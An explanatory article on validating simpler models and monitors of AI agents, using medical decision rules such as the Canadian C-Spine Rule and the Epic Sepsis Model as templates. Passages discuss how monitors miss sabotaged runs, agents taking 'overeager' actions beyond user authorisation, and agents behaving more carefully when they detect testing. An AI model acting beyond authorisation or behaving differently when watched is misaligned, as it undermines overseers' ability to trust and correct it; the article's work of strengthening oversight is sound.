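# How to validate a simplified model of an AI agent before relying on it for oversight

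## What a surrogate is and how medicine tests a decision rule

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and reading their results. A coding agent, for instance, opens files, edits them, runs commands and tries again when a test fails. The people responsible for an agent often cannot follow everything it does, so many of them consult something simpler, such as a short list of warning signs or a small model that estimates the chance of failure. They need evidence that this simpler substitute is trustworthy. Doctors need similar evidence for the scoring rules they use to decide who needs an X-ray or a blood test, and medical researchers have developed a sequence of tests to provide it.

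Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks the developer for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that developers approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably harmless, but people also stop reading the prompts. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories, here "allow" and "block") blocked 89% of the same commands. In August 2026, Anthropic made that classifier the default check for new sessions on its Pro, Max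 and Team plans.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so developers with more to lose may well do better than 13.6%, but they would have to do much better to close the gap. Longer stretches of work also make that harder. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it stops or someone interrupts it. The typical stretch lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones.

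### Agents, runs, surrogates and monitors

The developer in this example is the overseer, the person or automated system that decides whether an agent may continue, must stop or needs help. A run is one complete sequence of an agent's actions and observations on one task (many papers call it a "trajectory"). A surrogate is a simpler model that predicts all or part of an agent's behaviour and that the overseer consults instead of the agent. A monitor, such as Anthropic's classifier, is a surrogate or classifier that watches a run and raises an alarm.

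Some surrogates, such as a decision tree that assigns an action to each situation the agent might meet, aim to predict every action. They are usually judged by fidelity, which is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the agent on a stated set of inputs. A surrogate with high fidelity also copies the agent's mistakes. Fidelity must be very high for the surrogate to be useful over a long run. If errors were independent, a surrogate that matched the agent on 99% of single actions would get every action right in only about 13% of runs of 200 actions.

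A partial surrogate predicts one thing about a run, such as whether it will fail. A failure predictor does not predict which file the agent will edit next, but it is much easier to check, because the overseer can wait and see whether the run failed. It is also the kind of surrogate most like a medical rule, which typically predicts one outcome for one patient.

In work on AI agents, a surrogate is a model used in place of a system to predict what the system will do. Clinical trials use the word differently, and a "surrogate endpoint" is a measurement that replaces another measurement when researchers judge a treatment. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a guidance page from the US drug regulator, uses the example of blood pressure. Strokes take years to appear, so a trial of a new drug may measure blood pressure instead. The regulator accepts this because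 many earlier trials showed that lowering blood pressure lowers the risk of stroke.

### Derivation, external validation and impact analysis

A clinical decision rule combines a few findings about a patient into a probability or a recommendation. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) describes three main stages in developing and evaluating such a rule: derivation, external validation and impact analysis.

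Derivation means building the rule from data. Researchers record candidate findings in a group of patients, establish who had the outcome, and fit a statistical model to learn which findings help predict it and how much weight each should get. For example, Cowley and colleagues print a rule that estimates the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. It starts from a constant and adds 1.27 for a woman, 0.65 for a patient with a history of such nausea or of motion sickness, 0.72 for a non-smoker and 0.78 for a patient who receives opioids after the operation. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)) then turns the sum *s* into a probability.

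A fitted model performs better on its own data than it will elsewhere, because fitting also picks up chance patterns in the sample. Internal validation is meant to reveal this by testing the rule on data from the same source. The simplest method is to set aside about a third of the patients before modelling starts and test the rule on them. Cowley and colleagues prefer bootstrapping, which wastes less data. The researchers draw a new sample of the same size from their patients, with replacement, so some patients appear twice and others not at all. They rebuild the rule from scratch on that sample and compare its performance there with its performance on the original patients. The average difference over some 500 repetitions estimates how much the original result overstates the rule's performance.

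For an agent's surrogate, the equivalent is a test on runs that the builders set aside, from the same agent on the same kinds of task. Such a test can catch overfitting, but it cannot show how the surrogate will perform in other settings. *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition* (Mansmann and Ön, 2025) makes the same distinction, assigning reproducibility and overfitting to internal validation and transportability to external validation. Transportability is whether a rule keeps its performance outside the setting where researchers derived it.

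External validation tests the unchanged rule on data from another place, time or population. For the nausea rule, researchers keep the constant and the four weights as they were and check how well the rule predicts for new people. The mildest test uses later patients at the same hospital, and a harder one uses patients in other hospitals or countries. Cowley and colleagues consider success in a different kind of patient, such as children when the rule came from adults, the strongest evidence that a rule generalises. For agents, the tests might progress from next month's runs of the same agent, to runs on another company's code, to runs of a different agent.

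Rules often lose accuracy when applied to new patients. Staff elsewhere may measure a finding differently, or the disease may be rarer. A different case mix, which is the blend of easy and hard cases in a sample, can also change a rule's measured score even if the rule stays the same. Cowley and colleagues mention a rule for detecting serious bacterial infection in feverish children that did so much worse on new patients that it was useless for care. *A study to derive a clinical decision rule for triage* (Hess, Wells and colleagues, 2008) reviewed the existing rules for chest pain in emergency departments and found twelve that researchers had tested on new patients. None of the twelve consistently caught 98% or more of the patients with the heart problem in question.

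If a rule performs poorly only because the outcome is more common in the new hospital, adjusting the rule's constant may be enough to fix it. The adjusted rule then needs its own external validation.

Impact analysis compares decisions and outcomes with and without the rule in use. It needs a control group, and researchers usually randomise whole hospitals or practices, because a doctor who has learned a rule cannot forget it when treating the next patient. An accurate rule may still change nothing, because clinicians may ignore, misapply or override it. For this reason, Cowley and colleagues treat accuracy as a measure of *potential* impact only. *Clinical decision rules in primary care* (Heerink, Oudega and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a rule that passed every stage. The Oudega rule helps family doctors to exclude a blood clot in the leg with a short score and a blood test, so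 that fewer patients need an ultrasound scan. In everyday practice, doctors often fill in the score wrongly or use it for only some of the patients it fits, which reduces both the savings and the safety.

A screening tool's effect on care also depends on patients' choices. Moes, Dafsari and colleagues (*Grasping the big picture*, 2024) studied tools that identify people with Parkinson's disease who might benefit from treatments such as deep brain stimulation. Up to half of the patients whom a doctor considers suitable refuse the referral or put off the treatment, so even a perfect tool would change care for only some of the patients it identified.

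An overseer's alarm has the same weakness, since it helps only if someone acts on it and the action improves the outcome. One has to compare the intervention value, which is the expected outcome if the overseer steps in, with the expected outcome if the agent continues, because some runs that look likely to fail would have recovered if left alone.

Cowley and colleagues reproduce a five-level scale that shows what a clinician may do with a decision rule, given the kind of evidence behind it. The right-hand column below applies the scale to agents.

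| Evidence so far | What a clinician may do | Equivalent for an agent's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Derivation only | Nothing yet in patient care | The surrogate fits the runs that its builders used |
| Validation in one setting | Use the rule cautiously in similar patients | It predicts new runs of the same agent on similar tasks |
| Validation in varied settings | Rely on the accuracy of its predictions | It predicts across tasks, users and versions of the agent |
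| Impact analysis in one setting | Let it inform decisions, cautiously, in similar settings | One team's overseers decide better with it than without it |
| Impact analysis in varied settings | Use it in varied settings and expect better care | Overseers in many teams decide better with it |

### The other stages, and how few rules reach them

Cowley and colleagues list three further stages, taken from Stiell and Wells: establishing that the rule is needed, working out whether it is worth its cost, and getting people to keep using it. The first of these comes before derivation and is easy to skip. Heerink and colleagues cite critics of the STONE score, a rule for suspected kidney stones, who could not see what decision it was meant to inform and pointed out that it did no better than doctors' own judgement. Anthropic's experiment with the swapped prompts provides evidence about need, because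 it measured how often unaided people miss a dangerous command before testing whether a classifier does better.

Most rules never get past the early stages. *Number of Publications on New Clinical Prediction Models* (Arshi, Wynants and colleagues, 2025) estimates that researchers had published nearly 250,000 articles developing such models by 2024. In *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues traced the later papers that cited 109 of these articles, published from 1995 to 2020. Eighteen of the 109 had a model that was later externally validated, and one had a model with an impact assessment. The team also surveyed the original researchers and received replies for 34 articles. Clinicians had used models from 17 of these, but only four of those 17 models had been externally validated, and none had an impact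 assessment.

Cowley and colleagues report two older reviews with similar results. In one, 12 of 434 rules for primary care had an impact analysis, and in the other, none of 101 rules for children did. Machine learning has not changed this pattern. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 AI studies, found no prospective study of clinical impact among them.

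*Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models* (Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues, 2025) started with 56 models already in clinical use and found somewhat more encouraging evidence. Many of the models had some assessment of impact, and the results were generally favourable. But the paper counted pilots and simple before-and-after comparisons as impact assessments, and it rated 86% of the publications at high risk of bias. Only 27% of the models had been externally validated.

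Even a rule that seems promising enough to test in an impact study may not improve outcomes. Cowley and colleagues describe a review of 18 such studies in primary care. Ten found that the rule improved the main outcome, and eight did not.

### How to read the numbers of an alarm

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm on an agent's runs that it scores as bad. Its sensitivity is the share of bad runs that set off the alarm, and its specificity is the share of good runs that do not. But an overseer who sees an alarm wants to know the chance that this run really is bad. That chance is the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common bad runs are.

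Suppose the monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1 run in 10 is bad. Of 1,000 runs, 100 are bad, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the 900 good runs, which makes 45 false alarms. So 90 of the 135 alarms, or about 67%, are correct.

Now let only 1 run in 1,000 be bad and change nothing about the monitor. Of 100,000 runs, 100 are bad and the monitor again flags 90. But 99,900 runs are good, and 5% of them come to 4,995 false alarms. The overseer has 5,085 alarms to look into, of which 90 are right: about 1.8%. In general, writing *p* for the share of bad runs,

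positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless specificity is extremely close to 100%. Moes and colleagues describe the consequence for one of the Parkinson's tools. Its positive predictive value is low, so neurologists who follow it send specialist centres many patients who are not eligible for treatment.

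Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of the classifier that monitors the agent's actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions (a specificity of 99.6%) and let through 17% of 52 "overeager" ones, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised (a sensitivity of 83%). If 1 action in 1,000 were overeager, about one in six of the classifier's blocks would be right. The true base rate is unknown, but a low one is plausible because Anthropic, in its study of agent autonomy, judged that only 0.8% of agents' actions were irreversible, and actions both irreversible and unwanted must be rarer still.

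The 83% is also the less reliable of the two numbers. Nine misses in 52 cases are consistent with a true miss rate of about 9% to 30%, and showing near-perfect sensitivity would take far more cases. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

Most monitors produce a score, and the overseer picks the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more bad runs but also raises more false alarms. The operating point is the false-alarm rate and detection rate at the threshold in use. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the choice of threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. They illustrate this with ADNEX, a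 model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who choose the more extensive operation whenever the probability reaches 10% accept up to nine needless extensive operations for each malignant tumour they treat properly.

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases that have the outcome above cases that do not, across all thresholds. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 in an external validation on 894 women.

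Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated monitor gives each of a large set of runs a 20% chance of failure, about 20% of them fail. A score can rank cases perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change its AUROC, but a surgeon who followed the new probabilities would advise even the women at the highest risk against the operation they need. Similarly, an overseer told to stop any run with a failure risk above 30% would stop none if the monitor's probabilities were divided by 100.

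Researchers report calibration much less often than discrimination. In the sample behind the estimate of 250,000 articles, 80% reported discrimination and 28% reported calibration. Calibration can also worsen as the population, the setting or the agent changes, which is called calibration drift. Even excellent discrimination and calibration are not enough to justify using a model in practice. Van Calster and colleagues insist that no AUROC value shows that a model is useful, because none of these statistics accounts for the consequences of errors.

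### Where agents resemble patients, and where they do not

The comparison with medicine is strongest statistically. False alarms add up the same way whether the cases are runs or people, and a surrogate with many adjustable parts overfits a small set of runs just as a rule with many predictors overfits a small group of patients. Busy developers also skip steps, as busy family doctors do, and this can make an accurate tool worthless.

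In both medicine and AI, it is also hard to decide what counts as the truth. Moes and colleagues note that the main comparison of two Parkinson's tools rested on the opinion of five Dutch experts. When Anthropic compared real sessions under manual approval with sessions under its classifier, it used a model to grade the harm. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual sessions and 2.4% of the classifier sessions. All the sessions came from a pool that the company's safety systems had already flagged, and users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the difference may partly reflect who chooses which mode.

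Researchers can copy an agent, return it to the same point in a task, and run it twice, once with an intervention and once without. This gives them a large advantage over doctors, who never see what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. Even without a full replay, researchers can easily give different overseers identical cases. Anthropic's classifier judged the same 1,053 commands as the testers. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, the testers blocked 6 that it allowed, and 110 got past both. Because the commands were identical, a difference in case mix cannot explain the result.

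Unlike a thousand patients, who each have a different body, a thousand runs of one agent all come from a single system with one set of quirks. Those runs can show how well a surrogate predicts *that* agent on the tasks tested, but as evidence about agents in general they are closer to a sample of one.

Agents also change much faster than patients and medical practice do. The Oudega rule has stayed essentially the same for about 25 years, and the researchers who validated ADNEX on patients from 2015 to 2019 could reasonably expect a model built on patients from 1999 to 2012 to apply to them. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of its coding agent with OpenAI's. The tests used versions from mid-July, and Anthropic noted in a footnote that OpenAI had since released an update that could change the results. A good clinical validation may take two years, and an agent would go through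 several generations in that time. Overseers therefore need tests cheap enough to repeat with each new version, and they need to know roughly which changes are large enough to require retesting.

Finally, an agent may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a broken bone looks the same on an X-ray whether or not the patient is in a trial. If an agent is more careful in tests than in ordinary use, a surrogate built from test runs will model the careful behavior, and validating it on held-out test runs won't reveal the problem. Runs from ordinary use are therefore better for validation, even though they are messier and someone has to establish afterwards how each one turned out.

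## The Canadian C-Spine Rule, tested at every stage

The Canadian C-Spine Rule uses three questions to help emergency doctors decide which injured patients need neck imaging. It is one of the few decision rules to have gone through derivation, external validation and impact analysis. A Canadian group led by the emergency physician Ian Stiell ran all three studies between 1996 and 2006.

The cervical spine, or C-spine, is the part of the backbone in the neck. A fracture there can damage the spinal cord, so doctors order imaging freely. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007) report in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol to evaluate implementation* that Canadian emergency departments treated 185,000 alert and stable patients a year who might have such an injury, and 0.9% of them had a fracture. More than 98% of the X-rays showed no injury. An X-ray costs little, but patients often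 wait hours for one, strapped to a board in a rigid collar. Before building a rule, the group surveyed emergency doctors, and 98% of the Canadians said they would consider using one if it was sensitive and reliable.

### The rule and its derivation

The rule applies to alert adults with stable vital signs who have had a blow to the head or neck. Stiell, Wells and colleagues (2001), in *The Canadian C-Spine Rule for Radiography in Alert and Stable Trauma Patients*, set out three questions, which the doctor takes in order:

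1. Is there a high-risk factor? These are an age of 65 or over, a dangerous mechanism of injury (a dive, for example) and tingling or numbness in the arms or legs. If there is one, the patient needs imaging.
2. Is there a low-risk factor that makes it safe to test how the neck moves? These are a simple rear-end car collision, sitting up in the emergency department, having walked at any time since the injury, neck pain that began only later, and no tenderness along the midline of the neck. If there is none, the patient needs imaging.
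3. Can the patient turn their head 45 degrees to the left and to the right? If so, the patient needs no imaging.

A 30-year-old who walked away from a rear-end collision and can turn their head both ways goes home without an X-ray. A 70-year-old in the same collision gets one because the first question covers age. The order matters for safety because clinicians should not ask a patient to turn their neck until the first two questions have made a fracture unlikely.

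To find these questions, doctors in ten emergency departments examined 8,924 patients, of whom 151 (1.7%) had a clinically important injury, and recorded 20 standard findings for each. A second doctor independently examined some of the patients. Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics*, explain that the researchers developing the rule kept only findings that were strongly associated with injury and on which the two doctors agreed well. The researchers then combined these findings by recursive partitioning, which repeatedly splits patients by yes-or-no questions until the injured ones are concentrated in a few groups.

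The group measured agreement with the kappa statistic, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A finding that two doctors judge differently in the same patient is a poor basis for a rule that thousands of doctors will use, so the group required a kappa of at least 0.6 for each finding. If two doctors each picked 60% of patients for imaging at random, they would agree on 52% of patients (0.6² + 0.4²). At the same rate, a kappa of 0.6 means they agree on about 81%.

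The doctors wrote down their findings before any imaging. Otherwise, a doctor who knew about a fracture might have remembered the neck as more tender than it was. In blinded outcome assessment, whoever decides whether the patient had an injury does not know what the rule predicted, so the prediction cannot influence how they read a doubtful X-ray. Tests of monitors for AI agents need the same blinding, because people who see a monitor's score while they label runs as good or bad will tend to agree with it.

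In the derivation cohort, the rule had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 42.5%, and 58.2% of the patients would have been imaged under it. Only about 3 in 100 of the patients flagged for imaging had an important injury. That many false alarms is acceptable when each one leads only to an unneeded X-ray and a missed injury may leave someone unable to use their legs.

### How much 100% sensitivity proves

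The derivation study had almost 9,000 patients, but only the 151 injured ones could show whether the rule misses injuries. Suppose the rule's true miss rate is *m*. The chance that it catches all of *n* injuries is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For the derivation cohort, 3/151 is 2.0%, so the data are compatible with a rule that misses one important injury in 50. Stiell and colleagues accordingly give a confidence interval of 98% to 100%. (Published intervals usually leave 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one, which changes the 3 to about 3.7.) Another 10,000 uninjured patients would not have narrowed that interval at all.

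A doctor might prefer to know how often patients cleared by the rule turn out to be injured. The rule cleared about 3,730 patients, none of whom had an important injury, so the upper bound is 3/3,730, or about 1 in 1,200. This figure is reassuring mainly because injuries are rare. Even if a doctor decided by tossing a coin, more than 98% of the patients sent home would have no important injury.

The 3/*n* bound also assumes that the researchers fixed the rule before they saw the cases. They developed this rule on the same 151 injuries. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly builds a model on part of the data and tests it on the rest, but this only partly corrects for the advantage of testing a rule on the cases used to develop it.

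By the same arithmetic, a monitor that catches all 30 sabotaged runs in a test of 10,000 could still miss nearly 10% of such runs. To lower that bound to 1%, it would have to catch 300 out of 300.

### Validation against a rival

Stiell, Clement and colleagues (2003), in *The Canadian C-Spine Rule versus the NEXUS Low-Risk Criteria*, tested the unchanged rule on 8,283 new patients in nine Canadian emergency departments. They compared it with NEXUS, a five-item checklist that other researchers had already validated on 34,069 patients in the United States. Before any imaging, 394 doctors recorded what each rule recommended. The patients included 169 with an important injury.

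The Canadian rule had a sensitivity of 99.4% and a specificity of 45.1%, compared with 90.7% and 36.8% for NEXUS. It would have missed one patient with an important injury, compared with 16 for NEXUS, and would have required imaging for 55.9% of patients instead of 66.6%. Doctors seemed to agree more often on the Canadian rule, with a kappa of 0.63 against 0.47, but only 142 patients had a second assessment and the confidence intervals overlap. Vaillancourt and colleagues say that Canadian clinicians found the NEXUS items for intoxication and "distracting" painful injuries hard to judge consistently.

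These figures leave out 845 patients, about one in ten, whose doctors did not test whether they could turn their heads. Seven of them had an important injury. If the rule is counted as positive for all 845, its sensitivity stays at 99.4% and its specificity drops to 40.4%. If it is counted as negative for all 845, it misses eight of the 169 injuries, its sensitivity is 95.3%, and the difference in sensitivity between it and NEXUS is no longer statistically significant. The right figure depends on what the doctors would have done with these patients if they had been relying on the rule, which they were not yet doing.

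The researchers who compared the two rules had developed the Canadian one in Canada, and they tested both rules there. The evidence would have been stronger if a neutral team had found the Canadian rule better in American hospitals.

The validation study also recorded how doctors did without the rule. They sent home nine patients whose important injuries they had missed. Seven of these patients had X-rays that the doctors misread as normal, one had a first X-ray that was normal, and one had no X-ray. A rule about when to order X-rays could have helped at most the last patient, so its likely benefit was less imaging and shorter waits, with little change in the number of missed injuries.

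### The implementation trial

Accuracy did not guarantee that doctors would order fewer X-rays. The group's earlier, similar rule for ankle injuries greatly reduced imaging in several studies but had no effect in one where each hospital received only a single lecture about it. Stiell and colleagues also worried in their protocol that doctors would trust a rule about necks less, because a mistake there is much more serious.

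*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial in 12 Canadian hospitals with 11,824 patients. The researchers paired hospitals with similar imaging rates and randomly chose one of each pair to adopt the rule. Doctors at the chosen hospitals agreed to a policy of following it, attended a one-hour teaching session and received pocket cards. To order neck imaging, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it. The control hospitals carried on as usual, and their doctors did not know they were in a study.

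In the hospitals that adopted the rule, the share of patients who had imaging fell from 61.7% in the year before to 53.3% in the year after. In the control hospitals, it rose from 52.8% to 58.9%. The difference between the two changes is 14.5 percentage points.

Some of that difference may be due to chance. Despite the matching, the hospitals that adopted the rule started almost nine points above the controls, and unusually high or low rates tend to move back towards the average. In the second year alone, the gap was 5.6 points. But the researchers then withdrew the teaching and reminders and kept counting for another year without telling the hospitals. The gap grew to 8.6 points, with rates of 53.1% and 61.7%, which a return to the average would not explain. Under the protocol, the reminders were meant to continue during that year, so the test was harder than planned.

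This trial scores 5 out of 10 on PEDro, a database that rates the quality of clinical trials, partly because the researchers did not conceal the allocation or blind anyone. The lack of blinding matters less than in many trials because the main outcome was simply whether a patient had imaging.

To check safety, the researchers looked for missed injuries among patients who returned within 30 days and in the records of neurosurgical centres, and found none. The rule identified all 23 important injuries that they could score, but with so few injuries, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 85% to 100%.

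### Why paramedics needed their own test

The rule's success among hospital doctors did not show that it would work for paramedics, who have different training and may have only 15 to 20 minutes with a patient before setting off. Paramedics would also use the rule for a different decision, namely which patients could go without a board and collar. Standard practice was to immobilise the neck of every patient with a possible injury.

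Vaillancourt and colleagues validated the rule in seven Canadian ambulance services. Paramedics took a two-hour online course and a practical session, then recorded the rule's result for each patient while still immobilising everyone. The rule identified all 12 important injuries among the 1,949 patients whose outcome the researchers could establish. Its specificity was 38%, and using it would have reduced immobilisation from 100% of patients to 62.2%. Agreement was excellent, with a kappa of 0.93.

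The paramedics misapplied the rule in 16.4% of cases, always on the cautious side. In about half of these, they called a mechanism dangerous when it was not, and in the rest they did not check whether the patient could turn their head. None of these patients had an injury.

With 12 injuries, the confidence interval for sensitivity is 74% to 100%. Another 444 patients had no established outcome, and one missed injury among them would have lowered the measured sensitivity to 92%. The study also provides no direct evidence about the riskiest step, because the paramedics did not ask any of the 12 injured patients to turn their head.

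The group therefore planned a safety study of 3,000 patients in Ottawa in which paramedics would act on the rule. By then, Calgary and Nova Scotia were already using it in ambulances without a formal safety evaluation. Nearly two decades after the derivation paper, *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients* (Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues, 2020) set out the plan for a randomised trial in which ambulance services switch to the rule at different times.

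### How many cases a validation study needs

| Study | Patients | Important injuries | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | 8,924 | 151 | 100% (98–100) | 42.5% |
| Validation by doctors | 8,283 | 169 | 99.4% (96–100) | 45.1% |
| Implementation trial | 11,824 | 23 scored | 100% (85–100) | Not given |
| Validation by paramedics | 1,949 | 12 | 100% (74–100) | 38% |

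The trial had the most patients but one of the widest intervals. An older guideline, based on simulations, is to include at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without. Only the first two of the four studies in the table meet it.

Newer methods start from the precision that the researchers want. Shah, De Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *A Note on Closed-Form Solutions for Estimating Sample Size*, work with a formula that Riley and colleagues recommend for AUROC. The researchers choose the AUROC they expect, *C*, the share of people with the outcome, φ, and the largest standard error they can accept, SE. For large samples, the number of people needed is close to

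*N* ≈ *C*(1 − *C*)δ / (2 · SE² · φ(1 − φ)), where δ = (1 − *C*)/(2 − *C*) + *C*/(1 + *C*).

Suppose the expected AUROC is 0.8 and the researchers want a 95% confidence interval 0.1 wide. They need 302 people if half of them have the outcome, but 4,252 if only 1.8% do. Calibration and clinical utility have their own sample-size formulas, and a study meant to measure all three needs the largest sample size any of the formulas gives.

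The 3/*n* bound is a more direct guide for a yes-or-no rule like this one. At the derivation cohort's injury rate, it would take nearly 18,000 patients to collect the 300 injuries needed for a bound of 1%.

### How study design changes the result

A large sample does not help if the design favours the rule. Ban, Emparanza and colleagues (2016), in *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation*, compared 287 validation studies to see which design features went with better results. They measured performance by the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity:

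DOR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [specificity / (1 − specificity)].

A rule with 90% for both has a DOR of 9 × 9 = 81, and a useless rule has a DOR of 1.

Three study features were each associated with a DOR about twice as high. The first was a case-control design (2.2 times as high, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 4.3), in which researchers know who has the disease before they apply the rule, often because they recruited sick and healthy people separately. Such samples tend to lack the doubtful cases that make diagnosis hard. The second was differential verification (2.0 times), in which researchers establish the outcome in different ways for different patients. The third was a sample with fewer than 100 people with the outcome or fewer than 100 without it (1.9 times), and 87% of the studies had such a sample. This may be because small studies with disappointing results are less likely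 to be published, since a small sample does not by itself favour a rule.

Ban and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 10% risk of rheumatoid arthritis. One study of a set of diagnostic criteria reported 90% sensitivity and specificity, so a positive result would raise the patient's risk to 50%. But the study was small and had a case-control design, and correcting for both reduces the diagnostic odds ratio from 81 to about 19 and the patient's risk after a positive result to 32%.

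These corrections are rough. When other reviewers reclassified a sample of the studies, they agreed reasonably well about sample size (a kappa of 0.64), but hardly better than chance about case-control design (0.05) or verification (0.00). The original papers often described their methods too vaguely to classify. Blinding was unclear in 72% of them, so Ban and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. They found no clear effect of testing a rule only in familiar settings, but the estimate was too imprecise to exclude one.

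By these standards, the two large C-spine studies were well designed. Doctors recorded their findings first, and each study included more than 100 injuries. But the derivation study used differential verification, because some patients had imaging and others had only a follow-up telephone interview. An interview could miss a small fracture, though probably not many of the serious injuries counted in the study.

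Tests of AI monitors often resemble case-control studies. Researchers can stage as many sabotaged runs as they like and mix them with ordinary ones, which solves the problem of rare outcomes. But staged sabotage may be more obvious than real sabotage, and a monitor that easily separates the two sets may do worse on the ambiguous runs in between.

### What each stage revealed

During derivation, doctors filled in a form and the researchers worked out the rule afterwards, so nobody had yet applied it to a patient. The researchers could learn only from the validation study that doctors would skip the head-turning test in one patient out of ten. The rule also missed its first injury in that study. It could not have missed one in the derivation data, because the researchers had fitted it to those data.

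In the trial, where the rule's answer affected care, doctors completed the rule section of the form for 86% of the patients they sent for imaging, compared with 95% and 93% compliance in the group's earlier trials of its ankle and knee rules. They interpreted the rule correctly for 83%. In 40 cases, they ordered imaging even though they had concluded from the rule that it was unnecessary. Radiology technicians were supposed to hold back requests with an incomplete form, but were not always comfortable doing so. Imaging became more common at the control hospitals. A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed that trend and shown a fall of 8.4 points instead of a difference of 14.5.

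The rule was expected to shorten emergency department stays, but this remains unproven. In the validation study, patients who had no X-ray left almost two hours earlier than those who had one, but they may also have been less badly hurt. The trial was supposed to measure the rule's own effect on length of stay, but the funding agency cut the budget and Stiell and colleagues had to drop that part.

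## The Epic Sepsis Model, deployed before independent validation

Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals were using it by the time an independent team published a full validation in 2021. The developers of the Canadian C-Spine Rule, by contrast, tested it on about 17,000 patients before asking any hospital to follow it.

Sepsis is a reaction to infection so severe that it damages the patient's organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague, so hospitals want a warning. The Epic Sepsis Model gives each adult inpatient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 to 20 minutes. Staff receive an alert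 when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

The first version is a penalised logistic regression. Like the rule for nausea after surgery, it adds up weighted findings, but the fitting procedure shrinks the weights to reduce overfitting. The findings include vital signs, laboratory results, other illnesses and doctors' actions, such as ordering antibiotics.

The model came with Epic's records system, and a hospital that used the system already held the data the model needed. Epic's software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from three health systems, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to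 0.83, and 170 customers, some with many hospitals, were using the model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

### The 2021 validation

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range, and its calibration was poor.

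The hospital set its alert threshold at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. At that threshold, the model had a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It produced alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and 843 of those patients had sepsis. It produced no alert for the other 1,709 patients with sepsis.

Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the 843 patients. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. These 183 are 7% of all the patients with sepsis, not 7% of those whom clinicians had missed, as Jercich describes them, so the model must have flagged a larger share of the missed patients.

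In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the gap to two choices Epic made during development, not to a calculation error. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those US health agencies use.

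### Epic's reply

Epic replied that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital should do before it switches the model on. It said their threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would mean fewer false alarms for ward doctors and nurses. It also said that customers could see the full formula and accuracy figures, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed.

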